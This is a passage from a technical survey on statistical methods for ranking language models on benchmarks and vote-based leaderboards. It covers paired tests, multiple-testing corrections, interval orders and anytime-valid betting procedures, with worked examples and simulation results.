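The paired difference is 1 on the 33 items that only A solves, −1 on the 18 that only B solves, and 0 on the other 449. Its average is 15/500, or 3.0 points. Its variance is $51/500 - 0.03^2 = 0.1011$, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1011/500} = 0.0142$ and an error bar of 1.96 × 1.42 = 2.8 points. A's lead is therefore 3.0 ± 2.8 points, and the whole interval is above zero.

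Miller gives the general formula. For two estimated scores,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta_A, \hat\theta_B)$$

The covariance measures how much the two scores vary together. Both models are right on 73.4% of the items. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.77, or 61.6%. The difference, 0.734 − 0.616 = 0.118, is the covariance of their marks on a single item. The variances of the marks are 0.1600 and 0.1771, so the variance of the difference between them is 0.1600 + 0.1771 − 2 × 0.118 = 0.1011, as before. The correlation between the marks is 0.70.

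The overlap rule requires A to lead by 7.2 points, the sum of the two error bars (3.5 and 3.7). That would be too strict even if the models had answered different items, because independent errors rarely reach their limits in opposite directions at once. With different items, the error bar for the difference would be $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.7^2} = 5.1$ points. The covariance reduces it to 2.8.

Only the 51 items on which the models disagree help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 33 to 18 would occur 4.9% of the time. For a single comparison, this result is barely significant at the 5% level. This exact calculation is safer than the error bar when two models disagree on only a few items, even if the benchmark is long.

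### How much pairing helps

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores on the same questions. A model that scores 80% on 500 items would then need a lead of 3.5 points to be ranked above a close rival, half of what the overlap rule requires.

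Averaging over repeated runs can reduce the error further. Wang found that most of the error left after pairing usually comes from chance in the models' answers, which averages out over many runs. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be especially large for closely related models. In one example, two training runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), and one led the other on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged the results over five successive checkpoints, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

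### From pair tests to a partial order

Leaderboard maintainers can build the partial order from these comparisons without using score intervals. For every ordered pair of models, they test the hypothesis that the first is no better than the second, and they place the first above the second if they reject it. Six models require 30 tests, one in each direction for each of the 15 pairs.

With so many tests, some pairs will appear to differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared items. Without a correction, the pair tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. A Bonferroni correction across the tests reduced this to 4%.

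Holm's method is at least as powerful as Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The chance of any false rejection is still at most 5%, however the tests are related. To see why, suppose $m_0$ of the hypotheses are true. When the method first rejects a true one, it has rejected at most $m - m_0$ others, so the threshold at that step is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true hypotheses has a p-value at or below $0.05/m_0$ is at most $m_0 \times 0.05/m_0$, or 5%.

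Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 26.8–31.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 25.5–30.1% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 24.8–29.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 23.3–27.7% |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 23.1–27.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 21.6–26.0% |

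The individual intervals separate only the first model from the last. Bonferroni intervals separate no pair and leave all 720 rankings open. The paired tests do better. These are the four with the smallest p-values:

| Ordering tested | Lead | Standard error | One-sided p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 above Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 1.28 | 0.00002 | 0.0017 | Certified |
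| Instruct-v0.2 above Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 1.26 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | Certified |
| Mistral v0.1 above Yi-6B | 3.8 | 1.27 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | Certified |
| Mistral v0.1 above Qwen1.5 | 3.7 | 1.40 | 0.0044 | 0.0019 | Stop |

The four models in the certified pairs can be ordered in five ways. Yi-6B-Chat and Qwen1.5 can each go anywhere in the ranking, so there are 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 linear extensions. Without a correction, the tests would certify five pairs and leave 76 linear extensions.

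The third pair is borderline. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a single statistical model to all the results, with a pooled standard error of 1.30 points, that pair had a two-sided p-value of 0.0034. This is slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, so Bonferroni would drop the pair, leaving 240 rankings. Holm's method would keep it, because its threshold at the third step is 0.0038. An analysis that allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions lost most of the benefit of pairing, so its standard error was larger, at 1.57 points.

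### Why the guarantee carries over

The tests can never produce a cycle. They rank A above B only if A's observed score is higher, so a cycle would require a model to score higher than itself. The order of the observed scores is therefore always one of the linear extensions.

A partial order must also be transitive. If the tests certify A above B and B above C but not A above C, we add the missing pair, and repeat until nothing is missing. The result is the transitive closure of the certified pairs. As Khosravi and Huo point out, this step adds no error. If the first two orderings are correct, then

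$$\theta_A > \theta_B > \theta_C$$

so the third is correct too.

The coverage theorem also applies here. With at least 95% probability, the corrected tests produce no false orderings, so every pair in the transitive closure is correct too. The true ranking is then one of the partial order's linear extensions, as with score intervals. If some models are tied, every way of breaking the ties is also included. The argument doesn't require score intervals or any assumption about how the models' errors are related, as long as the tests control the error rate.

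When every model has answered the same items, closure usually has nothing to do. Let $d_{AB}$ be A's observed lead over B and $s_{AB}$ its paired standard error. The standard error for A and C is never more than the sum of the other two, so if both certified leads exceed $c$ standard errors,

$$d_{AC} = d_{AB} + d_{BC} > c\,(s_{AB} + s_{BC}) \ge c\,s_{AC}$$

So the evidence that A ranks above C is at least as strong as the weaker of the two certified results, and Holm's method would have certified it without closure. Closure matters when the models in a pair share only some of their items, because A and C may have too few in common for a decisive test.

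### A bootstrap correction

Holm's method allows for the worst possible relation between the tests. The actual relation is often milder, because A's lead over B and A's lead over C both contain A's error. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, estimate the relation from the data. On a benchmark, their method works like this:

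1. Draw a new set of items from the existing ones, with replacement, keeping all the models' marks on each item together.
2. For every ordered pair, calculate how far the new lead is from the observed lead, in standard errors, and record the largest value.
3. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.
4. Certify every pair whose observed lead exceeds the threshold.
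5. Remove the rejected hypotheses, recalculate the threshold for the rest, and continue until no new pair passes.

Recalculating the threshold doesn't raise the error rate. Until the first false rejection, every true hypothesis is still in the set used to calculate the threshold. A false rejection therefore requires the test statistic for a true hypothesis to exceed a threshold that already allows for all of them. The guarantee is approximate, since the bootstrap and the standard errors are accurate only with enough items.

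The bootstrap's first threshold is 2.85 standard errors for six equally precise, equally correlated models, compared with 2.94 for Holm's method. For 20 models, the thresholds are 3.54 and 3.65. The gain is therefore small. In Khosravi and Huo's comparison on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the bootstrap certified at most five percentage points more of the true orderings than Holm's method did.

The gain over score intervals is larger. Mogstad and colleagues simulated up to 50 populations with independent samples, so covariance gave their method of comparing pairs directly no advantage. The interval-based method still covered the true ranks almost 100% of the time, against a target of 95%, and its rank ranges were sometimes more than twice as long as those from direct comparison.

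The R package *csranks* implements this method. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) apply it to the mathematics scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its 95% range runs from 7th to 23rd because the statistical tests place six countries above it and 14 below it. This range has individual coverage, so it corrects only for the 36 comparisons that involve the United Kingdom. The calculation also treats the countries' scores as independent, which is reasonable because each country tests its own students. For models that answer the same questions, the user would also supply the covariances between their scores.

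### Testing whole rankings

*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2017) tests complete orderings instead of pairs. Three models have 13 possible orderings: six without ties, six with one pair tied, and one with all three tied. Exactly one of these is true, so only one of the tests could reject a true hypothesis, and each can be run at the 5% level without correction for multiple testing. The set of orderings not rejected contains the true one with at least 95% probability.

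Each test measures how far the observed scores would have to move, relative to their standard errors, to fit the ordering. In simulations, this did better than Tukey's method, a standard correction for comparing all pairs, when the true scores were close together or the data were noisy, though neither was always better. The number of orderings is a serious obstacle, since eight models already have 545,835, but Al Mohamad and colleagues found shortcuts that make the method manageable for about 50 models. Their method assumes independent, normally distributed scores, so it doesn't directly apply to models scored on the same questions.

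Testing whole orderings can rule out rankings that the certified pairs allow. Suppose the data show that models A and B average 75% and that model C scores 74%, but not how far apart A and B are. The true scores of A and B are $75 + t$ and $75 - t$, where $t$ could be anything from −3 to 3. At least one of A and B must be better than C, so C can't be first. But either could be below C, and either could be better than the other, so the tests certify no pair. That leaves six linear extensions, although only four strict rankings are possible: ABC, ACB, BAC and BCA.

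The possible scores here form a line rather than a box, and in all of them at least one of A and B is above C. A partial order can record that a particular model is above C, but not that at least one of two models is. Counting certified pairs therefore gives C a rank range of 1–3, while the possible rankings give 2–3.

### Orders that no intervals can represent

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they tend to fail on the same items. Suppose A and B belong to one family, C and D belong to another, and all four attempt the same 500 items. A solves 400, B 384, C 397 and D 381. The two models in each family differ on 24 items, of which the better model solves 20 and the other solves four.

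The lead within each family is 3.2 points, with a standard error of 0.97. Each lead is therefore 3.3 standard errors, which exceeds Holm's first threshold of 2.64 for four models. Both leads are significant, so A ranks above B and C ranks above D. Now suppose the correlation between families is only 0.2, which makes the standard error of a difference about 2.3 points. The largest lead between families, A's 3.8 points over D, is 1.6 standard errors, so no difference between families is significant.

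The direct comparisons put A above B and C above D, but they don't order either model in one pair relative to either model in the other. Half of the 24 possible rankings put A above B, and half of those also put C above D, which leaves six: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. The four score intervals all overlap, so the interval method would leave all 24.

No four intervals can produce this pattern, as we saw earlier. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that a partial order is an interval order exactly when it contains no two separate pairs of this kind. His proof shows how to draw the intervals when the pattern is absent.

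If the forbidden pattern is absent, then for any two models, the set of models below one contains the set of models below the other. Suppose this failed for models A and C. Then some model B would be below A but not below C, and some model D would be below C but not below A. Any other relation between the pair A, B and the pair C, D would put A above D or C above B by transitivity. Neither is the case, so the four models would form the forbidden pattern.

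We number the different lists 0, 1, 2 and so on, from smallest to largest. A model's lower endpoint is the number of its own list. Its upper endpoint is one less than the number of the first list in which it appears, or the highest number if it appears in none. Model A's lower endpoint is then greater than model B's upper endpoint exactly when B is on A's list.

The six models on MMLU-Pro pass this test. The lists are empty for four models, {Instruct-v0.1} for Instruct-v0.2, and {Instruct-v0.1, Yi-6B} for Mistral v0.1. The intervals are therefore 2–2 for Mistral v0.1, 1–2 for Instruct-v0.2, 0–2 for Yi-6B-Chat and Qwen1.5, 0–1 for Yi-6B, and 0–0 for Instruct-v0.1. These intervals reproduce the certified pairs but contain no information about the size of the scores.

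The two-family example also shows why adjusting the error bars wouldn't help. At Holm's first threshold, a lead must exceed 2.6 points within a family and 6.1 points between families. Suppose each model had one error bar and the overlap rule matched both requirements. The bars of A and B would have to add up to 2.6, as would those of C and D, so the four bars would total 5.2. But the bars of A and C would have to add up to 6.1, as would those of B and D, so the same four bars would total 12.2. Wang makes the same general point, that one error bar per model can't serve every comparison.

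The strength of the family effect depends on the models. In the MMLU-Pro data, the difference between the two Yi models has the smallest standard error of any pair, 1.13 points, while the standard errors for differences involving Qwen1.5 range from 1.33 to 1.40. This contrast is much weaker than in the invented example. Khosravi and Huo simulated an extreme case, with six models in two groups whose marks had a correlation of 0.55 within groups and −0.55 between them. Models became easier to order within a group but harder to order across groups.

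A leaderboard that uses paired tests therefore has to publish its certified pairs, since readers can't always recover them from intervals. Readers can still check a proposed ranking against that list. Counting the linear extensions may be harder, because the hardness results for general partial orders now apply.

### Ratings from votes

Bradley-Terry ratings raise a further problem because votes determine only the gaps between ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged, so whoever builds the leaderboard has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average rating or the rating of one reference model. That choice changes each model's error bar but not the error bar of any gap.

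Suppose three equally strong models each have 100 votes against each of the others. The 95% error bar for the gap between any two is 56 Elo points. The overlap rule gives different answers depending on the scale:

| What the leaderboard fixes | Error bars | Lead needed to avoid overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating | ±32 for each model | 64 points |
| Model C's rating | ±56 for A and B, none for C | 111 points for A and B, 56 for pairs with C |

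The errors of A and B have a correlation of −0.5 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. Treating them as independent can make the error bar on the gap between A and B too small. On the first scale, it would give $\sqrt{32^2 + 32^2}$, or 45 points, when the real error bar is 56.

When hundreds of models all meet each other equally often, fixing the average rating makes the correlations very small. Matchups on real leaderboards are less even. If two new models meet each other often but rarely meet older models, the votes give a much more precise estimate of the gap between them than of their positions in the table, and their ratings tend to be too high or too low together.

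The pair method handles all of this if the leaderboard calculates the standard error of each gap from the covariances of the fitted ratings. The method of Chetverikov and colleagues requires only approximately normal estimates and a reliable estimate of the covariances between them, so their software can use Bradley-Terry ratings. The leaderboard can instead bootstrap the votes, as long as it refits all the ratings together each time. The gap between two ratings still isn't a direct comparison, because it also reflects each model's votes against other models.

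### When score intervals are enough

An advantage of score intervals is that anyone can use them without the item-by-item results. They are also conservative, because the standard error of a difference is never more than the sum of the two models' standard errors. So if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is also significant at the 5% level in a paired test, whatever the correlation between the models' scores.

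The cost of this caution is a larger minimum lead. Here is the lead needed with 20 models that score around 80% on 500 items, if the correlation between their marks is 0.5:

| Method | Lead needed | Protects all pairs at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test without correction | 3.5 points | No |
| Individual 95% intervals don't overlap | 7.0 points | No |
| Paired tests, bootstrap threshold | 6.3 points | Yes |
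| Paired tests, Holm's first threshold | 6.5 points | Yes |
| Bonferroni intervals don't overlap | 10.8 points | Yes |

Bonferroni intervals are adequate if the leads that matter are well above 11 points, or if a leaderboard publishes only scores and standard errors. For a close race at the top, the paired tests are worth the extra work, though a small lead may still not be significant. The 3-point lead in the first example is significant when A and B are the only models compared, but if they were two of 20, Holm's first threshold would require a lead of 5.2 points, even with their high correlation.

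A lead can also be certain but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as 2 points, and certifying A above B only if the data show that A leads by more than the margin. A's lead of 3.0 ± 2.8 points would then fail even as a single comparison. This stricter test certifies fewer pairs, so the set of linear extensions gets larger and still contains the true ranking with at least the stated probability.

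## Leaderboards read while results are still arriving

The guarantees so far cover a single reading of the results, taken after a number of items or votes fixed in advance. People rarely use leaderboards that way. Readers return to Arena's table as new votes come in, and an evaluator running an expensive benchmark may check the standings after each batch of items and stop once the order looks clear.

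Each reading is another chance for a false ordering. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator tests the difference between them at the 5% level. A single test finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the evaluator tests the results so far after each of two equal batches, at least one test finds a false difference 8% of the time. This rises to 14% with five batches and 19% with ten. If items never run out and testing continues, a false difference is certain to appear eventually. An evaluator who stops at the first significant difference makes it the final result, even if more items would have removed it.

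Holm's method and the bootstrap correction account for the number of pairs compared but not for how many times the leaderboard is read. A leaderboard that people read while results are still arriving needs an anytime-valid procedure, meaning that the chance of making even one false statement across all readings is at most 5%.

### A bet on each pair of models

Khosravi and Huo replace the usual tests with imaginary bets. For every ordered pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on each item, betting that the first model will outscore the second. If $Z_t$ is the first model's mark on item $t$ minus the second's, the gambler's wealth after that item is

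$$E_t = E_{t-1}(1 + \lambda Z_t)$$

On a pass-or-fail item with $\lambda = 0.25$, the wealth rises by a quarter if only the first model passes and falls by a quarter if only the second does. Otherwise it stays the same.

If the first model is no better than the second, the gambler can't expect to make money on these bets. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a gambler who starts with one unit then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. In general, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the first model is better, no matter how many times anyone has checked.

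The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers, who bet fractions of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. In the earlier pair, which answered the same 500 items, A alone solved 33 and B alone solved 18. The five gamblers betting on A finish with 1.5, 2.2, 4.2, 8.9 and 2.5 units, an average of 3.9. That is far short of 20, although an ordinary paired test of the same results was just significant. If another 500 items split the same way, the average would be about 22. In this example, being able to check the results at any time requires roughly twice as many items.

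The gambler with $\lambda = 0.25$ does best here because the ideal stake is roughly A's lead divided by the share of items on which the models disagree, here 3.0/10.2, or 0.29. Staking more than about twice the ideal loses money in the long run even when A is better. In a simulation of six models with gaps of about 2 points, a single stake of 0.25 identified 7 of the 15 true orderings after 20,000 items, while the five-gambler average identified 14. Even the average can fail for very close pairs. If two models disagree on 20% of items and differ by less than 0.3 points, for example, all five stakes are too large and the evidence may never accumulate.

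The formula above treats the items as a random sample from a larger population. An evaluator may instead want the ranking on one fixed benchmark, and then only has to run the items in a random order drawn beforehand. The bets also become more informative near the end. Suppose A leads by 15 items after 400 of 500. If A is not better on the full benchmark, B must win the remaining 100 items by at least 15, so the expected difference on the next item is at most $b = -0.15$. The wealth is now multiplied by

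$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{Z_t - b}{1 + b}$$

which is above 1 even if both models get the next item right. With few items left, a tie on one of them is bad news for B.

### Discarding whole orderings

With several models, at least one gambler may get lucky on a false comparison. Khosravi and Huo deal with this by testing whole orderings (rankings that may contain ties), as Al Mohamad and colleagues did for a single reading. An ordering contradicts "A is better than B" if it puts B above A or ties them. The evidence against an ordering is the average wealth of the gamblers whose statements it contradicts, and the method permanently discards the ordering once that average reaches $1/\alpha$.

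One of their examples has three models, which have 13 possible orderings. At the 10% error level, we rule out an ordering once its average wealth reaches 10. Suppose the gambler betting that A is better than C has a wealth of 60, the one betting that A is better than B has 42, and the one betting that B is better than C has 5. The gamblers betting the other way have almost nothing left, so we can count their wealth as 0.

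| Ordering, best first | Wealths of the statements it denies | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Survives |
| A > B = C | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.3 | Survives |
| A > C > B | 5, 0, 0 | 1.7 | Survives |
| A = B > C | 42, 0, 0, 0 | 10.5 | Discarded |
| B > A > C | 42, 0, 0 | 14.0 | Discarded |
| A = C > B | 60, 5, 0, 0 | 16.3 | Discarded |
| A = B = C | 60, 42, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 17.8 | Discarded |
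| C > A > B | 60, 5, 0 | 21.7 | Discarded |
| B > A = C | 60, 42, 0, 0 | 25.5 | Discarded |
| C > A = B | 60, 42, 5, 0 | 26.8 | Discarded |
| B = C > A | 60, 42, 5, 0 | 26.8 | Discarded |
| B > C > A | 60, 42, 0 | 34.0 | Discarded |
| C > B > A | 60, 42, 5 | 35.7 | Discarded |

The leaderboard reports only the comparisons that hold in every surviving ordering. A is first in all three, so it ranks above B and C, while the order of B and C stays open. The partial order has two linear extensions, ABC and ACB.

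A Bonferroni correction for the six ordered pairs would require a wealth of 60 for each, so it would certify only A above C. Testing whole orderings does better because orderings are transitive. Consider any ordering that denies "A is better than B". If it places C level with A or higher, the wealth of 60 for "A is better than C" counts against it. If it places C below A, C is also below B, so the ordering denies only three or four statements, and a wealth of 40 for "A is better than B" is enough to discard it.

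### Why correlation does no harm

Any statement that contradicts the true ordering is false, so a gambler who bets on one faces fair or unfavourable bets. Each gambler's expected wealth is therefore at most one. The expected average wealth is also at most one, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This is true however strongly the models' marks are related. Multiplying the wealths would often produce larger numbers, but it generally requires independence, and the marks of models that answer the same items aren't independent.

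Ville's inequality then applies to the average. At the 5% level, the true ordering survives every reading with probability at least 95%, and when it does, everything the surviving orderings agree on is true. As in the single-reading version, this needs no correction for the number of orderings. The certified pairs at each reading form a partial order, and with the same 95% probability, the true ranking is among its linear extensions at every reading. Certified pairs accumulate, and none ever has to be withdrawn. If no ordering survives, the evaluator knows that an error has occurred.

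Correlation between models' marks affects how quickly the method certifies their orderings. Khosravi and Huo simulated six models with marks that were independent, positively correlated, or a mixture of positively and negatively correlated. When the models were tied, the method made a false statement in 1.5–2.0% of runs in every case. When their abilities were evenly spread, it had certified 70% of the true orderings by the halfway point with independent marks, and 96% with a correlation of 0.70.

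The guarantee for certified pairs also covers tiers. If all the certified pairs are correct, a model in tier 4 has a true rank of fourth or worse, and the corresponding statement holds for all models, tiers and readings at once. A model's tier number cannot go down as results arrive, and there are never more tiers than distinct true scores.

The surviving orderings can contain more information than the certified pairs. In another three-model example, A is first or tied for first in all four surviving orderings, but the only certified pair is A above C, which alone would allow A to rank second.

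Confidence sequences give score intervals the same protection. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each reading, that all contain the true score with the stated probability. If every model has one and the stated probability applies to all the sequences jointly, the overlap rule gives a correct partial order at every reading. As before, separate intervals lose the precision gained by comparing models on the same items.

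### What exact testing costs

Checking every ordering quickly becomes impractical as the number of models grows. If ties are allowed, four models can be ordered in 75 ways, eight in 545,835, and 20 in about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$. Khosravi and Huo check every ordering for up to about eight models and offer two alternatives for longer lists.

The faster method tests each pair separately but also counts indirect evidence. For "A is better than B", it starts with the gambler's wealth for that claim and adds, for each third model C, the smaller of the wealths for "A is better than C" and "C is better than B". It certifies the pair once the total reaches $M(M-1)/\alpha$ for $M$ models. In the three-model example this threshold is 60. "A is better than C" passes with 60 + 5 = 65, but "A is better than B" has only 42 and fails. The exact test would certify every pair that this method does, but this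 method can miss pairs that the exact test certifies.

With 20 models at the 5% level, the threshold is 7,600 instead of 20, but wealth grows exponentially when there is a real gap. In the example with 33 and 18 solved items, the best of the five gamblers doubles its wealth about every 160 items, so going from 20 to 7,600 takes around 1,400 more items rather than 380 times as many.

The other alternative uses integer programming, a general optimisation technique, to check whether any surviving ordering contradicts a claim. It gives the exact certified pairs for any number of models. It could be extremely slow in the worst case, but it solved every problem in the experiments. For 20 real models and 100 readings, it took about eight seconds in total. Halfway through a benchmark, the shortcut had certified an average of only 1.4 fewer pairs than this method, out of about 190.

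### Reading a leaderboard 200 times

To measure the damage from repeated readings, Khosravi and Huo simulated six models on 2,000 items and recalculated the rank ranges at 200 equally spaced points. They compared their exact method with Holm's correction, applied to two paired tests. One was an exact test based on the items where the models disagree, and the other used a normal approximation. These are the shares of 5,000 runs with at least one false statement:

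| True scores and readings | Holm, exact test | Holm, normal approximation | Surviving orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied, one planned reading | 3.3% | 3.6% | Not applicable |
| All six tied, 200 readings | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs, 200 readings | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No ties, but some gaps of 0.4 points, 200 readings | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The usual methods work as intended when the leaderboard is read once, at a planned time, so the errors come from reading it repeatedly. The new method's error rates are far below the permitted 5%, which suggests that it is cautious. But in a separate simulation with four tied models and a permitted error of 20%, it came close to the limit, discarding the true ordering in 18.4% of runs.

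Six tied models are a severe case, because most real models differ at least slightly, which makes false orderings less common. When the usual methods were applied to real results for 20 leading models, at most 4% of runs produced a false statement at any reading, excluding a test unsuited to one benchmark's fractional scores.

### How soon a real ranking becomes clear

The real results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, as it stood in January 2024. It had item-by-item marks for 395 models on six benchmarks. Khosravi and Huo put each benchmark's items in 50 random orders, read the results after every 1% of the items, and checked each certified pair against the ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows the share of true orderings certified, using the shortcut:

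| Benchmark | Items | All 395 models, halfway | All 395, at the end | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 86% | 99.6% | 50% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 77% | 99.2% | 49% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78% | 98.9% | 22% | 96% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 26% | 95.5% | 2% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 48% | 97.0% | 0% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 55% | 97.0% | 17% | 82% |

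None of the runs in the table produced a false pair. The full list is easier to order than the top 20 because most of its pairs are far apart. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, a typical run had not certified a single pair among the top 20 after half the items.

The high figures at the end apply only to accuracy on the benchmark's own items. By then the evaluator has seen nearly all of them, so little is left to estimate. Methods that treat the items as a sample from a larger population estimate generalized accuracy, which also covers similar items outside the benchmark. This is harder because those items remain unseen, and these methods certify only 55–58% of the top-20 pairs on MMLU even after the last item.

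The comparison is fairer at a single reading planned for the halfway point, because the usual methods are also valid there. The strongest of these was the step-down bootstrap of Mogstad and colleagues. Khosravi and Huo's method certified as many of the top-20 pairs as the bootstrap, or slightly more, on five benchmarks, but 17% to 21% fewer on TruthfulQA. At the one-quarter point, the usual methods were ahead by up to eight percentage points, so they are the better choice for someone who will definitely read the results only once, early on.

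### Stopping early, one model at a time

An evaluator can also save money by dropping models whose position is already clear. If the goal is to identify the top three models, the evaluator can stop testing a model once the certified pairs place it inside or outside that group. The wealth of every pair involving that model stays at its last value and still counts in the averages. The guarantee still holds because the decision to stop depends only on results already seen.

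On MMLU, this settled whether each of the 395 models was in the top 3 with about 344,000 answers, 6.2% of the 5.5 million in a full evaluation. On the other five benchmarks, it took 15% to 47% of a full evaluation and left up to nine models near the boundary unsettled on average. For the top 20 models alone, it took 31% of a full evaluation on MMLU, because nearly all of them are close to third place.

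Dropping each model once its status is clear saves more evaluation than stopping all models together. In a simulation with 20 models, dropping them individually required 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when every model continued until the last one's status was clear. Certifying the complete ranking required 90%.

Clinical trials often handle repeated readings by scheduling a few in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. With ten scheduled readings and no correction for the number of pairs, this approach settled the top three in 56% of the simulated runs and produced a false statement in 2.7%. The betting method settled the top three in 99% with a similar amount of evaluation. Adding a Bonferroni correction to the scheduled tests cut their success rate to 3%. The betting method does better partly because it uses the benchmark's fixed length, which the scheduled tests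 don't.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, found that averaging dilutes the evidence when a proposed top five is wrong because of just one or two pairs, since the wealth from those pairs is averaged with that of many uninformative ones. Their method instead gives each possible top group a single gambler, who bets against the group on the comparisons where past results contradict it most. For example, suppose the candidate top two are A and C, and the average scores so far are 80% for A, 51% for B and 49% for C. The gambler bets that B will outscore C on the next item.

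In tests with groups of 15 models, this method identified the top five with 41–47% fewer items than Khosravi and Huo's when every model answered every item. It can also choose which models answer each item, skipping any that aren't needed for the remaining comparisons and bringing a model back if its position becomes doubtful again. This version needed 36–38% fewer answers than the version of Khosravi and Huo's method that lets models drop out. There, a model has to answer every item until its own status is settled, even when only a few close rivals are still hard to separate.

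### What the evaluator has to fix in advance

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires a fixed list of models. Adding a model creates new orderings and changes which statements each ordering contradicts, so a leaderboard that keeps admitting models would have to reserve part of its permitted error for later additions or use a different method. The guarantee also requires that every model still being tested be scored on every item, and that a dropped model not return.

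The evaluator also can't use the results so far to pick the next item, for instance to separate two closely matched models faster, because that could favour one model and make the bets unfair. Giving up adaptive selection may be only a modest loss. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tested several adaptive ways of choosing questions and found that choosing at random sometimes did better.

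The guarantee also does not cover selective publication. If a developer tests many private versions of a model and publishes only the best, the rankings of the published models may be misleading even though each reading is valid.

### Votes and repeated runs

Votes need a different method because they don't score each model separately. Voters might usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking fits all three preferences. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this doesn't happen.

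Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, place bets on each pair of models and settle them with human votes. The evaluator can choose which models to compare next, and a tournament-like rule directs votes to the pairs that are hardest and most important to separate. This is an advantage over a shared benchmark, where every model must answer every question.

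Gu and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction across the ordered pairs, so with 20 models each gambler needs a wealth of 7,600. They use transitivity only afterwards, to infer A above C from A above B and B above C. This inference is valid only if voters' preferences contain no cycles. When Khosravi and Huo applied this correction to their benchmark simulations, their exact test certified about 7% more true orderings after 500 items and at most 3% more after 4,000. The type of data is therefore a better basis for choosing between the two methods than statistical power.

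Gu and colleagues assume the prompts are an independent random sample. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a single pair of models by letting the evaluator favour prompts likely to be informative. The calculation accounts for each prompt's chance of selection, so the error guarantee holds even if the predictions about which prompts will be informative are poor.

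A benchmark can also produce new results without any new items, because models may answer differently each time. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs combined, always because of three closely matched models. Khosravi and Huo's fixed-benchmark guarantee takes the recorded marks as given, so it doesn't cover this variation.

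When the same items come up in every run, betting item by item can make money even if neither model is better overall. Two models may have equal averages, with one reliably better on some items and the other on the rest, and a gambler can profit by staking more on the first group. In simulations with this pattern, an item-by-item version of Gu and colleagues' method certified false orderings too often. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by making each stake proportional to the item's weight in the final score. Their method certified 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K after two runs, and readers can check its results after every further run.

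## Many tasks: which average, and over which population

An overall score needs a weight for each task, and the weights can decide the ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 900 law questions and 100 maths questions. Model A scores 80% on law and 50% on maths, and model B scores 76% and 70%. If every question counts equally, A leads by 77.0% to 75.4%. If both tasks count equally, B leads by 73% to 65%. More data wouldn't settle which model is better overall, because the two weightings define different true scores.

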